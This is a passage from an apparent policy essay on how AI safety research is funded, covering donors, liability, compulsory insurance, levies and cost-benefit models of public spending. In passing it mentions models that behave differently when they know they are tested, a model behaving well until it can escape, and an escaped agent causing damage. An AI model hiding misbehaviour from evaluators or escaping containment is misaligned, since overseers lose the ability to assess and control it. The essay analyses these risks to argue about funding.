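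In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its main promise to stop, a pledge in its 2023 safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It replaced the pledge with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the rest continue at full speed. He may well be right, but this is the racing argument for why companies underinvest, and Kaplan is a founder of the company that is supposed to be the exception.

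All the pauses of 2026 followed something staff could see, such as a break-in or a bypassed filter, and the cancelled release followed bad test results. Anthropic's old pledge, which it gave up, would have applied whenever safeguards were inadequate, even if no model had misbehaved. That made it the commitment best suited to an unseen risk of catastrophe.

The difference matters because a developer that stops whenever it sees misbehaviour would keep going if a model hid the misbehaviour. Anthropic told investors that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess safety. But responding quickly to visible incidents may be enough if serious failures usually follow milder ones. We can't tell from the events of 2026 which is the case. We can also learn little from them about research budgets, since a company can pause for a month without funding any new studies.

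itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, rejects the charge that Anthropic is simply hypocritical, because the company has paid a real price for one of its safety positions. The harder question is who will have the authority to stop its next model now that the company is public. For now that is mostly the founders. A trust takes over when enough of them have left, but thezvi considers it a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

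### Donors

Donors can pay for research that has no commercial value. In 2011, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched what is now Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

The grant to Resolution shows how donors can support research that a company might neglect. Resolution began in June 2026 and announced the money in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026). It wants to use AI systems to help produce theory and rigorous experiments that would either increase confidence in alignment or provide evidence of why it is hard. The public would benefit from evidence that alignment is hard, but a company would have little commercial reason to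 look for it. The grant has a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

Resolution got its answer six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving took only 12 days to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says this kind of work is a natural role for philanthropy because governments will not move as fast.

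Companies have given outside researchers much less through their shared fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, awarded just over $5 million to 11 recipients in one round of its AI Safety Fund, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. UK AISI notes that Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back a British government fund for alignment research. Resolution's grant is about thirty times the Forum's round, but only about 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025.

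More money might not help much in the short run. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time and the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* also asks whether there are enough talented people to absorb the coming donations. If there aren't, a new government programme that paid for similar projects might mostly bid up salaries. This is perhaps the strongest argument that private money is enough for now, though it would weaken as more researchers finished their training. But some research is also limited by computing power, which money can buy immediately.

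### Wealth from AI company listings

Donors expect much more money once shares in AI companies can be sold. The table combines sums based on Anthropic's listing price with estimates by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, reported in The Business Times' *US blockbuster IPOs are creating new millionaires*.

| Source of money | Approximate value | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI | $220 billion | OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 |
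| Pledges by Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | The founders choose the causes and the timing |
| Anthropic's matching of staff donations | $60 billion | Many staff can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of its shares | $75 billion | Anthropic has not disclosed how it will govern the fund |

These figures are rough. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's stake at only $130 billion. Ransohoff expects the new wealth to add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to charitable giving. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, that would be $1.85 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

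But nobody has promised that 5%. Anthropic has suggested its fund might address AI's effects on jobs, and says safety research will continue inside the company. Many of the likely donors also care about global health and animal welfare. In the Spear's article *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, philanthropy adviser Ben Morton Wright said he was not yet seeing hard evidence of billions being committed to big problems.

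The value of these gifts also depends on the share prices of the companies that the research is supposed to examine. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", like a financial contract whose value follows the price of something else. In October, when Anthropic hoped to list at $2 trillion, 5% of its shares would have been worth $100 billion. At the actual price they were worth $75 billion. The $25 billion difference would have paid for more than 150 grants like Resolution's.

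The correlation does little harm if AI companies lose value because progress has stalled, since there is then less danger to study. It is much worse if a serious accident frightens investors, or if a developer with no charitable pledges takes the lead, because the money then shrinks while the danger stays the same or grows. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Altman signalled that OpenAI would delay its listing amid mounting safety risks, so the same concern that makes outside research more urgent also delayed a large source of funding for it.

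Donors could reduce this problem by selling their shares early and investing in other industries. The problem also concerns future funding more than current funding, because most of Coefficient Giving's money so far has come from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune.

### Independence, permanence and legal powers

Even a donor with plenty of money may be too close to the companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but the non-profit's wealth still depends on Anthropic's success. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving's predecessor, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

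These ties could make findings harder to trust, though they do not show that any donor has influenced one, and Berger denies that his organisation is "the Anthropic Foundation". Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving supports, helped to investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could reasonably question the connection to Anthropic, its main competitor, and the public could wonder whether the next investigation would be impartial if it concerned Anthropic.

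Donors can also stop giving. Resolution starts with a single funder, and Coefficient Giving's latest support runs for two years at Redwood and three at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Public money can be cut too. Berger gives the example of American foreign aid, where he says the US government "catastrophically cut" some amazing work. But a government can at least set up an institute by law and give it a regular budget, so that ending it takes a public decision.

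The clearest limit on donors is that they cannot compel companies to cooperate. Redwood could investigate because OpenAI brought it in, and no grant, private or public, could have forced the company to open its records. That would take a law giving a public body the right to see them, and the body would need money for staff who could use that access. Berger, who does not want the companies to regulate themselves, sees philanthropy as a way to build this expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and expects that regulators could later hire the people it has trained.

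## The case for making developers pay

If companies underinvest in safety because other people bear most of the harm, a government could make the companies bear more of it. Developers would then have a reason to fund safety research themselves, and officials would not have to guess which projects deserve money. Developers would also have a reason to slow or abandon work that is too dangerous, which a research grant alone would not give them.

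The main tools differ in who picks the research and in what happens after a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

| Tool | Who pays | Who chooses the research | If the harm exceeds anyone's ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The developer, after the harm | The developer | Most victims get little or nothing |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer, after a smaller accident | The developer | The developer has paid towards it in advance, but only if a smaller accident came first |
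| Compulsory insurance | The developer through premiums, then the insurer | The developer, under conditions the insurer sets | Cover stops at the policy limit |
| Levy | Developers, before any harm | Whoever spends the revenue | Developers have already paid, but victims may get nothing |
| Required share of research budgets | The developer, every year | The developer, within the legal definition of safety | The rule provides no compensation |

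### Strict liability and the judgment-proof problem

Under ordinary American negligence law, people harmed by an AI system have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that this would be difficult because the victim must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. The law does not count a decision not to build the system as such a precaution.

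Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants courts or legislatures to treat developing unpredictable AI systems in much the same way. Each developer would then choose whatever research saved it the most in damages.

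This works only as long as the developer can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person can lose only $30,000, so they take no more care than if the damage were $30,000. Lawyers call such a person or company judgment-proof.

In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) the probability of an accident, L the loss it would cause and y the assets of whoever causes it. The public is best off with the level of care that minimises x + p(x)L. A company that is worth less than the loss and cares only about its expected profit minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it takes account of only a fraction y/L of the harm.

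A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most 1% of a $100 trillion loss. A project that cut the probability of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $100 billion to the public but only $1 billion to the company. The company might pay less than 1%, because staff could leave after a bankruptcy and take much of its value with them, and it would pay nothing after an extinction.

Shavell also found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, which counts against Weil's proposal. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and a court would call the company negligent for skipping the project. Skipping it would then cost the company 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion on average. Doing the project removes that liability, so the company would spend up to $10 billion on it. Under strict liability it would spend only $1 billion, because it still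 has to pay if the disaster happens anyway. But this advantage of negligence depends on courts knowing what research a careful developer would have done, and they probably don't know that in such a young field.

Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises the price they pay to insure against injury by more than the extra safety is worth.

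### Punitive damages for near misses

Because there is a limit to what companies can pay, Weil proposes collecting some of the money before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. When a smaller accident could have been far worse, he wants courts to add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

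Suppose an escaped AI agent does $100 million of damage, and the evidence suggests that one such escape in a thousand would cause a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic loss from each escape is then $100 billion, which the court would add to the ordinary damages. A $1 trillion company could pay this, and would have a strong reason to study how agents escape.

But if one escape in fifty led to catastrophe, the award would be $2 trillion and the company would go bankrupt. The method can charge this company for the full risk only if near misses are at least a hundred times as common as catastrophes.

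American law would have to change first. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. Legislatures could also announce the rule before the first serious accident, whereas courts have to wait for a case.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that increasing damages for small accidents to reflect the risk of catastrophe would work well. Such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, and courts would have very little evidence for estimating how likely a small accident was to have been a catastrophe. If their estimates varied a lot, a company might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

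Weil concedes that his framework would not work well if decision-makers expected few warning shots (smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger). It could even encourage a company to prevent the small accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore tie the award to how much precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, seems to have in mind cases like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which he argues involved weakened safeguards and breached containment, the same failures that would lead to the gravest scenarios. But a court would have nothing to punish if a model behaved well until it could escape for good. Liability also can't do much about racing because, as a post from the Institute for Law & AI points out, courts could not reasonably hold one developer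 liable for the harm that follows when its progress makes rivals hurry.

### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the man in Shavell's example bought full coverage, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for $70,000 of damage that he could not have paid for himself. A law requiring him to buy insurance would make him pay for part of a distant loss each year through his premiums.

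Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning people take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken them otherwise. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews research finding that pollution insurance appears to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as major oil spills, but sometimes increases small, frequent pollution.

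Weil now favours compulsory insurance over licensed private auditors. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, whereas an insurer that misjudges the developer's risk has to pay the claims. In 1894, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because they had to pay for fire damage and needed to know which electrical equipment would cause it.

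But insurers can go bankrupt too. The largest companies can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, which is 0.02% of a $100 trillion loss. Weil accepts that extreme risks would hardly affect premiums, and he wants public oversight of them. He still expects some benefit, because tighter security and containment reduce both ordinary claims and the chance of a catastrophe.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes that developers share any losses that one of them cannot pay, which would give each company a financial reason to monitor the others. Even together, however, they could not cover the losses from a large catastrophe. Four companies worth $1 trillion each could cover 4% of a $100 trillion loss, or a quarter of the $16 trillion that COVID-19 is estimated to have cost the United States.

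American nuclear operators have shared the losses from nuclear accidents since 1975, but they did not build an effective system for policing each other until after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. This suggests that companies find it fairly easy to ignore a bill they would have to pay only after a disaster.

### A shared insurer that funds research

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Cristian Trout asks whether insurers could make frontier AI safer despite moral hazard. Trout works at an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

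Trout concludes that large technology firms could pay $20 billion in damages, but that many start-ups plausibly could not. Anthropic was worth around $60 billion at the time and has since listed at $1.5 trillion, so the problem has become smaller for at least one leading developer. To his surprise, Trout decided that developers' inability to pay damages was not the main distortion insurance could correct. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

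He sees more potential in correcting races between developers, spillovers, overconfident founders and the damage that one careless developer could do to the whole industry's reputation. Nuclear power is his main precedent. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute that inspects plants and conducts research. They also own a mutual insurer, which covers only members of the institute and uses the inspections to help set premiums.

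Trout would require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, each with about $2 billion or more of cover against named catastrophic risks. They could not use their own insurance subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge their parent companies. Commercial insurers would probably refuse to provide much more than $500 million. Trout sees this as an opportunity for the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. It could threaten to make insurance companies jointly provide cover at a higher price if the developers didn't form one.

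A mutual would have more reason to fund research than any one of its members. In the worked example, a $2 billion project paid off for four companies together but not for one alone. If all four belonged to a mutual, it would save on claims from all of them. Car insurers have done something similar by funding a research institute and developing crash tests long before the federal safety agency did.

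Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout expects premiums of 6–10% of the policy limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars. At 10%, four developers with $2 billion of cover each would pay a total of $800 million a year. Most of that would have to stay in reserve for claims, so much less would be left for research.

Trout expects the mutual to support research on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, tests for dangerous capabilities and possibly interpretability. He does not expect it to pay for entirely new, speculative ways of building AI that have no bearing on its members' existing products. Existential risks would remain uninsurable, so the mutual would reduce them only where the same precautions also prevent smaller disasters.

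Insurers would also find it hard to set prices, because they can see how large a developer is but can't easily tell whether its safety research is any good. They could still charge more for riskier activities, or refuse cover to companies that skip certain precautions. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers deal fairly well with dangers they have thought about, such as nuclear accidents. They did badly with the 2001 terrorist attacks and the long pandemic lockdowns, which they had not foreseen.

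Under negligence law, a single insurer might even oppose better safety standards. Courts usually compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit claims by keeping standards low. This is a good reason to combine compulsory insurance with strict liability, despite the advantage Shavell found for negligence.

### A levy with quadratic matching

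A levy takes money from developers before any harm occurs, so it does not depend on anyone surviving to collect it. Economists use the term "Pigouvian tax" for a tax that charges people for the harm they impose on others. The main difficulty is setting the rate. For example, the American oil industry pays a fixed sum per barrel into an oil spill fund, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one.

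Trout proposed a more precise levy in 2024, with the government acting as insurer of last resort. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size. A government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and experts would estimate in a regular survey how likely a model of a given size is to cause them. A one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion disaster would justify a fee of $100 million, and a one-in-10,000 chance a fee of $10 billion. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about such a small probability.

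Developers know a lot about the risk but have a reason to understate it. Trout would therefore use a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how the others will answer, and they earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group expects 10% of respondents to choose an estimate of one in 10,000 and 20% do, those who chose it earn a bonus. Respondents earn the most by being honest only if they expect most of the others to be honest, so the agency would recruit mainly independent experts. It could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

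Trout wants to spend some of the revenue on research through quadratic financing, a rule for matching private contributions with public money. If the contributions to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If four developers give $1 million each, the square roots of their contributions are 1,000 each and add up to 4,000. The square of 4,000 is 16 million, so the project gets $16 million, with $4 million from the developers and $12 million from the government. The government would add less to the same $4 million if it came from fewer developers.

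| Contributions | Project receives | Public top-up |
|---|---|---|
| One developer gives $4 million | $4 million | Nothing |
| Two developers give $2 million each | $8 million | $4 million |
| Four developers give $1 million each | $16 million | $12 million |

When four developers contribute equally, an extra dollar from one of them brings the project about four dollars. This makes up for each developer getting only a quarter of the group's total benefit.

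The rule needs protection against cheating, because one company could give $4 million through four subsidiaries and collect the $12 million. Trout also says the survey method and the matching rule need more testing.

A deeper problem is that developers would choose the research. The matching rule is based only on what a project is worth to its contributors, so it serves the public well only if the fees make developers care about the full risk. Even then, they might not support a study of why alignment is hard, because its results could raise all their fees.

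The government could not really insure anyone against extinction either because, as Trout notes, governments are also judgment-proof in the face of existential risks. For those risks, the fee is useful only as an incentive and a source of research money.

### A required share of research budgets

The simplest rule would require developers to spend a set amount on safety. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors called for major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. A legislature could make this a legal requirement for companies.

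A legal requirement would involve a lot of money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024. A third of that is about $1.7 billion, more than ten times the grant to Resolution, and the company's budget has probably grown since. Every developer the requirement covered would also have to comply, so none would lose ground to the others by doing so.

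But a developer could meet much of the requirement by relabeling existing research. Suppose it spends $1 billion of its $9 billion research budget on catastrophic risk and $2 billion on training its chatbot to follow instructions. If the law counts both as safety, the developer already spends a third of its budget on safety and doesn't have to change anything. A narrower definition would prevent this, but regulators would then have to inspect individual projects to decide which count. Even an honest company would have no particular reason to choose good projects, because it would get the same credit for bad ones.

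### Research that still lacks a payer

These tools would probably do the most to encourage research that prevents accidents within a few years, such as work on containing AI agents or detecting when they exceed their instructions. A developer facing damages or higher premiums could see how much money such research saved. A mutual insurer could also pay for some general research that no single company would fund, as long as it reduced claims.

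An insurer would have much less reason to fund early theoretical research. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 2% chance of succeeding. Success would save the mutual $200 million a year in claims for ten years and cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The mutual's expected saving is 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million, so it would turn the project down. If such a cut in risk is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans, as estimated earlier, the project's expected benefit to them is $68 billion.

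Liability would not help, because no court could find that the missing theory caused a particular accident. A spending requirement would produce the money, but a developer could spend it on something closer to its products. A levy could pay for the project if somebody other than the developers decided how to spend the revenue.

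## The case for large public spending

Research that nobody else will fund could still waste public money if it costs more than it is worth. The best-known attempt to estimate its value is by the Stanford economist Jones. He assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to reduce the chance that it kills everyone.

### Jones's model

A typical person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period of several years, AI may kill everyone. The chance that it does, δ(x), falls as x rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life is worth V, which a discount factor β reduces a little because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to maximise

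u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where u(c) is the well-being they get from consuming c now.

Another dollar for safety means a dollar less to consume, which costs the person u′(c), the well-being from the last dollar of consumption. The same dollar lowers the risk by −δ′(x), and survival is worth βV. It makes sense to keep spending until the cost and the benefit of the last dollar are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

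Now multiply both sides by x and divide them by u′(c)c. The left side becomes x/c. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s). The right side splits into three factors:

s/(1 − s) = (effect of spending) × (risk) × (value of life)

The effect of spending is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk, δ(x), falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life, βV/(u′(c)c), is the value of the rest of a person's life as a multiple of what they consume.

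Jones first tries deliberately low values. He supposes that 1% more spending would lower the risk by a hundredth of 1% of its size, for example from 1% to 0.9999%, so the first factor is 0.01. He sets the risk at 1% over the next two decades. The value of a statistical life, $10 million, is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. This gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

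Because s is so small, s/(1 − s) is almost equal to s, so the answer is about 1.8% of GDP, or roughly $560 billion for the United States. Jones's January 2025 draft called spending at least this much "likely optimal". By March he had changed this to "could be optimal", which seems wiser, because the 0.01 is a guess.

### The full results

The rough case treats the three factors as fixed, although each of them depends on how much people spend. The full model therefore gives the risk a definite shape:

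δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. The baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, half of which unlimited spending could remove. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The baseline places no value on future generations.

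The best share of GDP to spend each year is then 15.8%. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this share in the March 2025 version of the paper.

| Case | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
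| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share to spend falls if spending is much less effective, because the money is wasted, and also if it is much more effective, because a smaller sum is enough.

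Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn ones. For example, the risk ranged from 0 to 2%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best level was zero in 12.8% of the runs. In a January 2026 article for Stanford's business school, Jones repeated the main results and told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

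The model recommends spending nothing when even the first dollar costs more than the safety it buys. As an approximation, this happens if

ξ × T × WTP < 1

In this formula, ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and WTP is what people would be willing to pay to eliminate all the removable risk. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above one. If spending were a fifth as effective, or the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would fall below one and the best amount to spend would be zero.

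### Ten years of benefits, one year of costs

These results seem to contain a units error that makes a large difference. The 0.6 means that people would pay 60% of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and, in the model, removes only two-thirds of that risk, so it would not be worth the cost.

The model appears to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If the costs also cover all ten years, people would pay only 6% of GDP a year to remove the risk. The test for zero spending then gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.06 = 0.3, so the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. Without the approximation, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety.

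The problem appears even without the model. Spending a year's GDP would cost about $85,000 per person. Lowering everyone's risk of death from 1% to 0.75% is worth $25,000 per person if a life is worth $10 million. By the method the US government uses for road safety, spending a year's GDP on that reduction would not be worth the cost.

Once the costs are counted in full, spending is worthwhile when the risk is above about 2.4%. The model's optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Risks of 5% and 10% are also the medians from the last two AI Impacts surveys, although the surveys did not limit the question to the next ten years and included permanent disempowerment. People who believe the risk is that high can therefore still use the model to defend enormous spending, but people who put it at 1% can't, at least under the baseline assumption about how much spending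 reduces the risk.

The rough case is more convincing. Its 1.8% makes sense as a total rather than a yearly amount. Spread over ten years, that would be about $56 billion a year, still far more than anyone spends on this research today.

### The missing number

The model's results depend most on its assumption about how much spending lowers the risk of extinction. Jones had no data from which to estimate this, so he tests a wide range of values. In the baseline, $100 billion would lower the risk by about one chance in 90,000. At $10 million each, American lives are worth $3,400 trillion in total, so spending $100 billion would break even for Americans if it lowered the risk by one chance in 34,000.

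A good research programme might easily do better than that, because it would presumably fund the most promising projects first. The baseline is also a strange guide to research budgets, since it is based on a hypothetical in which society spends everything it produces in a year on safety. We can infer very little from that about what the first few billion dollars would achieve. In an August 2025 talk, Jones suggested that $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. This would be right if the money were about three times as effective as in his baseline.

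Most of the spending in Jones's model need not go to research. He uses the word "mitigation" for anything that lowers the risk, and in his talk he listed slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, as possible strategies. He compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Most of that 4% was output that people did not produce because they stayed at home, rather than government spending. A country that delayed a profitable technology for a year would also be giving up output, which counts as spending in the same sense even if the country funded no research.

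The distinction matters because the field could not absorb 1% of American GDP, or $310 billion a year, in the near future. Coefficient Giving's budget is about a three-hundredth of that, and it already has more promising projects than people to work on them.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They ask what a planner acting for all humanity would pay to avoid an AI takeover that ends in extinction, and find that even a low probability justifies substantial spending on safety and alignment research. If research cannot eliminate the risk, the planner may prefer not to build the technology at all, unless well-being keeps rising without limit as wealth grows, in which case the gains from success can outweigh the loss. Their result strengthens the case for caution, but placing a high value on survival can support either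 funding safety research or not building the technology.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

A government can decide whether to fund a particular set of projects without modelling the best possible budget. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, address this simpler question for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade.

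A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 5 billion of the world's roughly 9 billion people. Under this definition, an American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Their proposed measures include better laboratory safety, early detection of new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in three steps:

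1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and loses 7% of its value for each year of delay, it is worth $646 billion today.

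So the package passes the cost-benefit test, even though each assumption is unfavorable to it. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today, and their share alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

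Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations for a political reason. Longtermists, who give great weight to people in the distant future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many good lives. Shulman and Thornley object that a government that accepted this argument would have to impose extreme costs on living people for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to build sealed colonies where people train to restart civilisation. Voters would reject such a policy. Under cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them, and American agencies have had to use this method for major regulations since the Reagan administration.

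This is a better argument for public spending than Jones's model, because each step is something a finance ministry already does, but it has the same weak point. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. The figure is plausible, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement. It implies that a dollar is about twenty times as effective as in Jones's baseline, although the catastrophes they count could leave almost half of humanity alive.

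Shulman and Thornley's package includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, only about 3% of its itemised costs. Most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one chance in 65,000. This seems a low bar, but the sum is also only $1 billion a year, and Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than that in 2026. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, they estimated that less than $100 million a year was being spent on catastrophic AI risk.

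Donors may therefore have already covered the AI budget in the original proposal. But under cost-benefit analysis, the government should fund every project whose benefits exceed its costs, not stop at a fixed total. The case for more spending today depends on whether good projects remain after donors have chosen theirs. Those most likely to remain are early theoretical work and investigations of companies that donors own shares in.

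### Cheaper ways to save lives

Under American policy, $10 million is the most the government would pay to save a life, but many lives can be saved for far less. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) presented Jones's results on a forum (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025). A commenter replied that charities recommended by GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar, save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. At that price, $10 million would save about 2,000 lives with near certainty, whereas nobody knows whether AI safety research will save anyone.

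Impatient_Longtermist agreed with the comment but answered that Jones was applying the test American policymakers already apply to American lives, not looking for the best use of a dollar worldwide. A government that funds safer roads at up to $10 million per life saved cannot consistently reject AI research on the grounds that malaria nets save lives more cheaply, since the nets also cost less per life saved than the roads.

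This reply is fair, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the government should spend money on nets rather than roads. Comparing actual costs helps answer that person. The factor of 2,000 compares the cost of saving a life with nets to the most an American agency would pay to save one, not to what the research would cost per life saved.

| Spending | Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved worldwide | Cost per life |
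|---|---|---|---|
| Charities recommended by GiveWell | – | – | About $5,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, $400 billion | 0.1 points, with 5 billion deaths | 5 million | $80,000 |
| The same package, their preferred estimate | 0.5 points, with 5 billion deaths | 25 million | $16,000 |
| A $100 billion project against extinction | 0.1 points, with 8 billion deaths | 8 million | $12,500 |
| A $2 billion project against extinction | 0.1 points, with 8 billion deaths | 8 million | $250 |

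The last rows show the two illustrative projects from the earlier worked example. For a cut of 0.1 percentage points in extinction risk, research is more cost-effective than the charities if it costs less than $40 billion. The objection is therefore strong against very large budgets but much weaker against the cheapest and most promising research. People who agree on all the numbers may still disagree about how to compare a near-certain rescue with a small chance of saving everybody.

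A middle option comes from health economics, where many American analysts judge medical treatments by the cost of each year of healthy life they add. At a threshold of $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley calculate under cautious assumptions that their package is worth at least $412 billion, only just above its cost. At the older threshold of $50,000, the same assumptions would value the whole package at less than its cost, though they believe that many of the individual measures would still be worth funding.

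### When regulation is blocked

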